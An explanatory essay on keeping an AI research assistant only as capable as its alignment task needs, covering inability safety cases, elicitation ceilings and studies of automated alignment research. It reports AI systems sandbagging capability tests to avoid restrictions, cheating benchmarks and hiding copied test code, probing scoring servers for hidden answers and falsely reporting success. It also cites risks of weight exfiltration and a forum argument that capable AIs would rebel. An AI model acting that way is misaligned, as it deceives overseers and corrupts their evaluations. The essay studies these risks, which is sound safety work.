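# Keeping an AI research assistant just capable enough for its task

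## What it means to limit an AI research assistant, and why do it

Limiting an AI research assistant means giving it the skills its research needs while withholding, as far as possible, those that could do serious harm. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment researchers now hand much of their own work to AI systems, and a system good enough at research may also be good at breaking into computers or planning the production of a pathogen. If the system lacks these harmful skills, users can't misuse them and the system can't use them to pursue something its operators never wanted.

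Suppose a research group wants to make a small language model less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and to agree with them when they are wrong. The group gives the experiments to an AI assistant. The assistant writes practice conversations in which a user asserts something false and the reply politely corrects it. It trains the small model on them, counts how often the model still agrees with false claims, reads through the failures and proposes the next experiment. This work requires programming, some statistics and the ability to recognize evasive prose. It does not obviously require knowledge of virology or skill at finding vulnerabilities in other people's software. Before it starts, the group therefore has to decide how capable the assistant must be and what it should be unable to do.

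### The parts of an assistant

Developers build the assistant and the small model it experiments on in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. A language model is a neural network, made of simple connected processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned something about nearly every subject in the text, including dangerous ones, which is why an assistant can have skills that nobody asked for.

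Post-training then shapes this raw model for use. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and people or an automatic check score them to reward good ones and penalise bad ones. The sycophancy experiments all use post-training, so the assistant never pre-trains anything.

The small model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so the assistant can retrain it freely. If the assistant's own weights were public, anyone could retrain the assistant too, and run it without the group's safeguards.

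An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human supervision. A model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model can then write a line of text that starts a training run, read the error message if the run fails, and try again. An assistant's abilities depend on both the model's weights and the scaffold, so developers can limit the assistant by changing either one.

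### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when set up and prompted well, whereas a propensity is what it tends to do. Sycophancy is a propensity, since a sycophantic model may have all the knowledge it needs to correct the user. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) releases tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to answering without the necessary information. Its method comes from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). In the usual model of a capability, the chance of success on a task rises with ability. For a propensity, the method instead gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and the system does well only if its tendency lies between them. A financial adviser, for example, can be too cautious or too bold for a client. So while it makes sense to put a ceiling on a capability, the best value for many propensities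 is somewhere in the middle.

A system's abilities do not fully determine what it will do. Romero and colleagues recount that the earlier study trained a program to predict whether a model would succeed on a question, first using the abilities the question demands and then adding the model's estimated propensities. Adding the propensities made a difference on tests where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage, because even an able model gets those wrong if it answers anyway.

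A system that cannot do a harmful thing will not do it, whatever its motives and whoever instructs it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a justification for releasing a model on the ground that the model lacks the skills to do serious damage, however hard it tries. This is called an inability argument, and it is one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

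In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe how to argue that an AI system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs stand-in tasks that any system capable of causing these catastrophes could do. The system must fail these tasks even after being trained to succeed at them, and the developers need reason to think that this training would bring out the skill if it were there. The system must also keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during use. Finally, the red team must be roughly as resourceful as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be hard to justify, because a team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task and someone else may later write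 a better one.

Other safety arguments accept that the system has dangerous capabilities. A control argument relies on monitoring and barriers, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the system's good conduct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it from one that could but works under restrictions. The case for the restricted system also requires assurance that nobody will modify it to use its dangerous skills and that nobody will steal its weights. The paper puts training a model to refuse harmful requests in the same class as true inability, which is a mistake for the present purpose because a model that refuses still has the skill, and propensities are easy to change. Romero and colleagues propose to shift them with only a system prompt, the standing instructions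 a model receives before a conversation. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of the company's model Claude that was just as smart.

Propensities still matter. Bengio and colleagues write that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to examine a model's propensities and the opportunities its surroundings give it, not just its capabilities. But inability is the strongest available argument for a system's safety where a developer can show it, and this is getting harder for the most capable general models.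 Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Deliberately limiting an assistant lets a developer argue from inability again, at least for one job.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

An AI system can be limited in its autonomy, generality, or intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence here means competence at the task in hand. A system can easily be high in one and low in another. For example, a chess program can outplay every human but do nothing else, while a robot lawn mower works unsupervised with very little competence at anything. Systems high in all three are the hardest to control, and lowering any one of the three makes a system easier to control.

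The methods differ in which property they touch and in whether they act on the weights or on the scaffold.

| Method | What the developers do | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Train a model chiefly on the skills the research needs, often starting from a small one | Generality, and intelligence if the model is small |
| Data filtering | Remove material on a chosen subject before training | Generality |
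| Unlearning | Change a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill | Generality |
| Tool restriction | Give the assistant only the tools and permissions its task requires | Autonomy |
| Context limits | Restrict what the assistant sees and remembers, and how long it works on one problem | Autonomy, and some intelligence on long problems |

For the sycophancy assistant, autonomy seems the easiest of the three to cut, because the assistant can run its experiments on a closed set of machines with no internet access. Its intelligence can be reduced until the experiments start to suffer. Generality is harder to cut, because people can be wrong about anything, so a model can be sycophantic about anything. An assistant with no medical knowledge would have trouble judging whether the small model had agreed with a user that a dangerous dose was safe.

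### The requirement in symbols

The group's two questions become two conditions on the assistant, which the formula calls $m$:

$$U(m) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{e \in E} C_d(m,e) < \delta_d \ \text{ for every } d \in D$$

The assistant's usefulness, $U(m)$, is its score on the assigned research in the set-up the group will actually use. The task floor, $\tau$, is the lowest score at which the work meets a stated standard. $D$ is a list of hazardous domains, such as biological weapons or computer intrusion, and $d$ is any one of them. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and $E$ is the set of elicitation methods the evaluators try within a stated budget: better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts, and fine-tuning. $C_d(m,e)$ is the assistant's result in domain $d$ under method $e$. Its highest result across the methods in $E$ is its ceiling in that domain.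 The ceiling must stay below the danger threshold $\delta_d$, above which the group judges the assistant unsafe for the planned use.

The maximum is there because failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model can have a skill but not show it because the prompt was poor or the right tool was missing. It may even hold back. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would bring restrictions. But one success under any method shows that the model has the skill.

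Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger threshold for computer intrusion is solving 40% of a set of test tasks. The assistant solves 12% with a plain prompt, 20% with extra tools, 31% with fifty attempts at each task and 46% after fine-tuning. The average, about 27%, is well below the threshold, but the maximum is above it. An attacker who wanted the skill would go straight to fine-tuning.

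In the danger condition, trying another method can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a measured ceiling is only a lower bound on the true one. The budget matters too, because with unlimited money anyone could train almost any skill into the assistant from scratch. Evaluators also need to decide what $m$ includes. If the limit is in the scaffold, $E$ has to contain attempts to get round the scaffold. If theft of the weights is a realistic threat, evaluators should test the bare weights as well.

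The condition also treats each domain separately, so a very low score in biology cannot make up for a high one in hacking. This is prudent, but Bengio and colleagues caution that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well. Two skills that are each below their thresholds could be dangerous together. A careful group would add known combinations to the list $D$ as separate domains.

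The formula doesn't guarantee that any assistant meets both conditions, and researchers disagree about whether one can meet them for the more ambitious kinds of alignment work.

### Leike's automated researcher

The idea that an AI alignment researcher only needs to be good enough goes back to a proposal that Leike first wrote up in 2022, when he was at OpenAI. He wanted people to build and align a roughly human-level automated researcher, then have it work on aligning superintelligence, instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly. In 2023, OpenAI gave him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a team, a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

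In an interview that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike named two requirements: a system smart enough to do the research, and a way of aligning it so that it actually does the work. He also came close to stating a danger condition. He said the worrying skills were telling coherent lies, copying its own weights out of the company's servers and persuading an engineer to copy them out. Researchers could measure how good a model was at these skills and compare that with how good it was at helping. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the idea was that models should not be too good at such "scary tasks", and Leike agreed. He also did not think the assistant needed long-run goals. It could do small, self-contained jobs, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting the next one, and people could string them together.

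Limiting an AI research assistant can ease the alignment requirement but not replace it, because inability rules out only harms that require capabilities the task does not. Leike worried that a clever system might present results in a way that gave it or a related system more power once people acted on them. This kind of deception uses skills that the research itself needs. The sycophancy assistant could be very bad at virology and hacking and still slip a flaw into the training conversations or report a success that never happened.

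By January 2026, Leike's stated aim was a model that was as good as human researchers at alignment research, and aligned enough that people would trust it with the work more than they trusted themselves. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and could run standard jobs, such as evaluations and fine-tuning, mostly on its own. Those jobs make up most of the sycophancy project.

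### What limiting costs

The most obvious drawback of limiting an assistant is that it becomes less useful. Few skills are purely dangerous, and removing one usually removes some harmless ability too, as the case of the medical questions suggests. Leike called the capability lost to a safer design the "alignment tax", and in 2023 he was not very worried about it. He told AXRP that a chatbot with a high alignment tax loses customers to its rivals, but an automated researcher does not compete in a market and only has to be useful to the people who run it. He saw the real alternative as hiring more humans, which does not scale well.

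Limiting an assistant also takes labour, because somebody has to filter the data or train the model, devise the stand-in tasks and run the elicitation. Clymer and colleagues want the argument to hold for the whole period of use, so each retraining of the assistant and each notable advance in scaffolds is a reason to run the tests again.

Leike's comparison with human hires is out of date, however, because a group that limits its assistant today could probably rent a stronger, unrestricted model the same afternoon. An informal poll that Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved* gives some idea of how tempting that is, even to the people most alert to the risks. Around November 2025, alignment managers said they would rather lose 10 to 25% of their staff than their AI assistants and coding tools. If the limited assistant is much worse than what they can get elsewhere, somebody will run the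 sycophancy experiments with the unrestricted model, and the limits will protect no one.

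## Finding the least capability the research needs

The group first has to find the task floor, the least capability that meets its research standard. General benchmark scores won't show where that floor is, so the group has to try increasingly capable models on the work itself and keep the weakest one that passes.

### The procedure

A research project contains several kinds of work, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. *RSI-Prime*, a 2026 paper on training models to train other models, cites a finding by Lim and colleagues that the agents they studied could repeatedly repair broken code and relaunch training, but rarely revised their initial strategy when the results came in. A single overall score would hide that difference, so the group splits the project into tasks and sets a pass standard for each. It should set these standards before it sees any results, because afterwards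 it will be tempted to lower them for a model that nearly passed.

For the sycophancy project the standards might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | What the group asks of the model | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Find published methods for reducing sycophancy | 8 of the 10 papers on an expert's list |
| Coding | Write the training and scoring programs | Programs reproduce a known result in 9 of 10 trials |
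| Experiment design | Propose the next experiment from a log of earlier ones | Researchers who don't know the source would run 7 of 10 proposals |
| Running experiments | Carry a training run through to the end, repairing failures on the way | A usable model in 9 of 10 trials |
| Interpreting results | Review results in which someone has planted errors | 8 of 10 errors found |
| Judging safety | Decide whether the retrained model is fit for release | No reliable standard, so people decide |

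The group then gives each candidate model the same tasks with the same scaffold and the same budget of time, computing power and human help. It looks for

$$m^* = \text{the weakest } m \text{ for which } U_t(m, s, h, b) \ge \tau_t \text{ for every task } t$$

Here $U_t$ is the score on task $t$, which depends on the model $m$, the scaffold $s$, the human help $h$ and the budget $b$, and $\tau_t$ is the pass standard for that task. If one model does everything, it must be capable enough for the most demanding task. The group can often do better by giving the literature search to a small model, or the most demanding task to a person.

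Models can't be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. If two models are both capable enough for the research, the group should prefer the one that scores lower in the hazardous domains, even if it is larger.

The group also needs some complete runs, because a model that does well on each task separately may still often fail the whole project. If a model succeeds at each of five tasks 90% of the time, the failures are independent, and any failure ruins the project, it completes the project only $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of the time.

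### Three models and twenty runs

Suppose the group tries three models as the assistant on the complete sycophancy job, again with invented results. In each run the assistant has ten hours on one GPU. A run succeeds if the retrained small model agrees with far fewer false claims on a hidden test and still agrees with true ones. Without the second condition, a model that disagreed with every claim would pass. The group will accept an assistant that succeeds at least half the time, because a failed run wastes only ten hours and the group can detect it with the hidden test.

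| Assistant | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Medium | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Large | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate from a small sample. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

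with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. With $\hat p = 0.55$ and $n = 20$ this comes to $(0.646 \pm 0.238)/1.192$, or about 34% and 74%.

The group can drop the small model, whose whole interval lies below 50%. But 20 runs are too few to distinguish the medium model from the large one. Their intervals nearly coincide, and one more success for the medium model would erase the difference. If their true rates were 55% and 60%, the group would need roughly 1,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

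The group only needs to know whether the medium model meets the standard, not which model is better. It can't tell yet, because the medium model's true success rate could be as low as 34%. A model with a true rate of only 45% would succeed in 10 or more of 20 runs about 41% of the time. If the observed rate stayed at 55%, the group would need about 400 runs to bring the lower end of the interval up to 50%.

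If the group can't afford that many, it should start with the medium model. If that model is too weak, the hidden test will show too many failures and the group can move up to a stronger one. If the group starts with the large model, its results won't show that a weaker one would have been enough. This reasoning depends on failures being visible, and in some research they aren't.

### Weaker and stronger models on the same work

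Very little published work compares weaker and stronger models on the same alignment research. The closest comparison is in *PostTrainBench*, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), though it concerns making models more capable, not better aligned. They gave AI agents a small raw model, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. Each agent worked on all 28 combinations of four small models and seven benchmarks.

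The three Claude models below all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The scores are weighted averages over the 28 combinations.

| Agent or comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small models without training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% |
| Small models without training, shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

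The stronger model did better, but the least capability needed depends on the standard the agent has to meet. Sonnet 4.6 passes if the agent only has to double the untrained model's score, but if it has to beat the score the untrained model gets when shown a few worked examples, Sonnet 4.6 fails and Opus 4.6 passes. Rank and colleagues expect early gains to be fairly easy because untrained models often fail by putting answers in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning can fix. Approaching the performance of the developers' own versions would probably take harder methods, so a group with that goal would need a much more capable agent.

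The ranking of the models also changes from task to task. Small models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% at calling software functions correctly, against 23.8% for those trained by Sonnet 4.6. On a coding benchmark, the models trained by Sonnet 4.6 did better, at 42.4% against 24.7%. This reversal may be partly luck, since Sonnet 4.6 had one run per combination and Opus 4.6 had three, with results that varied a lot. Still, it is a reason to test how much capability the task at hand needs rather than rely on a general ranking.

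A good scaffold can improve results as much as a stronger model can. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI, the scaffold made by its developer, OpenAI, but only 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, barely above the score with no training at all. A group that tested it only in OpenCode would have concluded that the job needed a much stronger model. The scaffold made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. A good scaffold was also not enough for every model. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, and many of its runs ended early without a valid trained model.

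So a capability floor applies to the model, the scaffold and the human help together. Saying that a job needs Opus 4.6 is incomplete, because better tools or an hour of a researcher's time might let a weaker model do it. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a set of tools for post-training, with reusable instructions for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents with these tools consistently beat agents that had only a command line on the tasks in PostTrainBench. Specialised training might also let a model with modest general ability do the job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes collecting records of agents' post-training work and fine-tuning a model on them to build the skill into its weights.

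Using the same scaffold for every model makes the comparison fair, but that scaffold may suit one model badly. Before rejecting a weaker model, the group should read the logs of its failed runs and fix any problems that better tools or clearer instructions would solve. This takes much less effort than the elicitation required in a test for dangerous skills, because the least capability the research needs concerns only what the assistant does in ordinary use.

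An agent's time and reasoning budgets also affect its score. After one hour, agents averaged about 10 to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, so a shorter test would have understated its ability. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at its high reasoning setting than at medium, while GPT-5.3 Codex did better. Rank and colleagues estimate that ten hours on the GPU costs up to about $30. At that price, the 400 runs that would settle the case of the medium sycophancy assistant would cost $12,000, not including the cost of the assistant itself.

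There is also some evidence that extra capability leads to more cheating. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, and was flagged 12 times in 84 runs for using test material in training. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 cheated on four benchmarks. Even so, the scores of any floor test need an audit, because a model that passes by copying the answers has not shown that it can do the research.

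### Nine copies of Claude and one score

Two studies from Anthropic show what stronger agents can do on alignment research itself. The earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addresses a problem that stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training examples for a strong one, and many of the labels are wrong. The goal is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as if the labels had been right.

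The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

$P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's score, $P_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and $P_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's score after training with the new method on the teacher's labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of $(75-60)/(80-60) = 0.75$. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher. In this example, each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. A point changes it more when the gap between the teacher and the strong model is smaller, so a little noise in the test can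 then move the PGR a lot.

The teacher was an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own closed workspace, helper code, the earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions the copy submitted. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

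The comparison with the human researchers is uneven because the humans tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose among methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect a good fit to that particular test.

How well the methods work on other tasks is better evidence of research skill. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker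 at code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, using the company's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own leanings, and corrects the labels before training. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's leanings too crudely for the method to work. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as a lower-scoring one, so nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does at that scale.

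The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and according to Anthropic they disqualified the entries they caught. When a scored task is used to find the floor, a pass is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards against cheating.

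The nine agents progressed much faster when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction than when the agents chose their own and soon settled on similar ideas. Even without those directions, they reached almost three times the human baseline. A fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to planning, coding and testing it, made the agents perform worse because it stopped them from trying a small experiment first. This seems to conflict with the success of the structured tools in *AutoTrainess*. Possibly agents benefit from having good procedures available, but strong agents do worse when forced to follow them in order. A weaker model might need more of the structure that held Opus 4.6 back, but Wen and colleagues did not test one.

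Their result therefore sets an upper limit on the capability this problem requires. Opus 4.6 was capable enough with this scaffold, these directions and a carefully built scoring server, but a much weaker system might have been too.

### Ten alignment failures

The later study is much closer to the sycophancy project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

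For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, and submitted its code to a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could not copy behaviour from themselves or any stronger model, so improvements had to come from the training method.

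The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark $b$ it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$-th root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This pushes the agents towards methods that work on all the benchmarks.

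The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvement was real in three ways:

- They tested the retrained models on another benchmark that the agents had never seen or heard of. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries over several turns to provoke the bad behaviour. The agents' methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation.
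- They applied the methods to larger models, from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the unseen benchmark held up.

This is much stronger evidence that the agents did useful research than a high score on the benchmarks they were optimising. The check for side effects was weaker. An automatic test rejected methods that damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but it could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for half of them it fell by around 10 points or more. A group that needs its small model to stay useful should write a stricter limit into its pass standard.

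The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates their typical performance.

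Using the human ideas as starting points gave a more informative test. In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues had the agent begin by implementing one researcher's idea, which it could then revise or abandon. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas did not help either. So for these problems, an expert's first idea alone would not make up for using a weaker model, unless weaker models benefit from such ideas more than Opus 4.8 does. All the runs also began with the same survey of human research, so even the agents that chose their own direction had human ideas to draw on.

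Other kinds of help did seem to matter. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Removing the forum where they shared results lowered the figure from 23.3% to 17.1%, while removing internet access did not detectably lower it. Each condition was run only once, so the differences could be noise. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than the researcher agents, wrote the survey, which suggests that literature search requires less capability than the rest of the job.

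People gave much of their help before the agents started. They chose the failures and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that it measured the right thing. An assistant would have a harder job if it had to decide for itself what counts as sycophancy and build a test for it.

In a further experiment, a weaker researcher, Claude Sonnet 5, had to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a limited assistant, but it doesn't show the least capability the research needs, because Sonnet 5 worked on a different model, handled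 all ten failures at once and could only create data, not new training methods. Nobody gave Opus 4.8 the same job for comparison, and the two models are close in ability anyway.

For the sycophancy assistant, the published evidence shows that Opus 4.8 is good enough but doesn't identify any model that is too weak. The group would have to find the minimum capability itself. This is worth doing because some AI companies treat the ability to automate AI research as a danger in itself.

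### Research without a reliable check

Everything so far relies on a score we can trust. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research has no such score. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where a good answer is harder to specify. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

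The most important of these is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, because they cannot put the system in a position to do serious damage and see what happens. They must judge how much they can learn about the new system from these substitutes, then combine the evidence, which is difficult because different experiments can be wrong for the same reason.

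Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all ten mislead is still 20%. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each experiment were sound and honestly reported.

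Like human researchers, AI agents that aren't scheming can still produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the agents' errors may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but an error in a safety assessment might be discovered only after people had deployed a dangerous system.

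Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. They cite some warning signs in recent models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch errors like these fairly easily because they know the task was impossible, an advantage they don't have on fuzzy tasks.

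The procedure sets the task floor at the weakest model that passes, but on these tasks passing can only mean that reviewers approve of the work. A stronger model might then pass more often because its errors are more persuasive. And if a weak model makes errors that reviewers miss, the group will set the floor too low and see no failed runs to correct it. Results from the coding and training tasks do not help much, since it is unclear how far skill at these carries over to judgement. Even the scorable tasks require some judgement. In the sycophancy project, someone has to decide which false claims to test and whether a polite, evasive reply counts as agreement.

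Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test that could narrow the gap. One uses questions that a specialist can answer reliably but other reviewers cannot, so there is a correct answer to compare with. The other uses research projects that ended after the model's training data was collected. The group could give each candidate the early records of such a project, ask what conclusions they support, and compare its answer with what the researchers eventually found. If the medium assistant did as well as the large one on a few dozen of these, the group would have some reason to trust it with interpreting results.

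It would have much less reason to trust either with the final decision on safety, because no finished project supplies the answer. It makes sense to leave that decision to people, so the assistant's minimum capability doesn't have to cover it. But they will base the decision largely on experiments that the assistant chose, ran and summarised.

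## Deciding whether useful and dangerous capability can be separated

Once the group knows roughly how capable its assistant must be, it has to decide whether to go ahead. If every model capable enough for the task also crosses a danger threshold, a capability limit low enough to be safe would stop the research.

In the simplest case, all of a model's skills rise together with a single general ability, $g$. Let $g_\tau$ be the lowest general ability at which the assistant meets the task floor, and $g_d$ the lowest at which it crosses the danger threshold in domain $d$. A safe and useful level exists only if

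$$g_\tau < \min_{d \in D} g_d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sycophancy assistant needs a general ability of 40 to do its task, and that it becomes dangerous in AI research at 45, in computer intrusion at 55 and in biology at 70. The group could then use any model with an ability of at least 40 but below 45. If the biology threshold were 35, no model would qualify unless the group could make one worse at biology without making it worse at research.

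For biology, the group seems to be in that second position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to say which models cross this threshold, but as a precaution it has treated even Claude Sonnet 4.6 as if it does. Claude Opus 4.8, which reduced sycophancy for Chen and colleagues, is stronger than Sonnet 4.6. So if the group sets its danger threshold at CB-1, it can't assume that any Claude model known to be good enough for the research is safe enough as released.

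The group would have to lower one skill without lowering the others, and Anthropic's findings on whether this is feasible are mixed. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity and attributes its skill there to general improvement, which suggests the two are hard to separate. But Claude Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, even though they score almost the same on Anthropic's index of general capability (161.3 and 162.1), which suggests this skill can vary separately.

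The two models also performed very differently when asked to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target protein but not to a near-identical one, with a day and $10,000 to spend. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after it gave up on avoiding the second protein, and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that models of similar general ability can differ a lot in a particular skill.

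### The case that no safe level exists

One author on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, argues that no AI can be smart enough to solve alignment and still too weak to rebel. The argument has four premises:

1. To solve alignment, an AI must think for a long time about what AI systems want and how to reconcile conflicting values.
2. An AI that can do this will notice if its own goals conflict with its developers' goals.
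3. They will conflict, because developers know how to train for competence but not for goodness.
4. An AI this capable could defeat humanity or design a successor that could.

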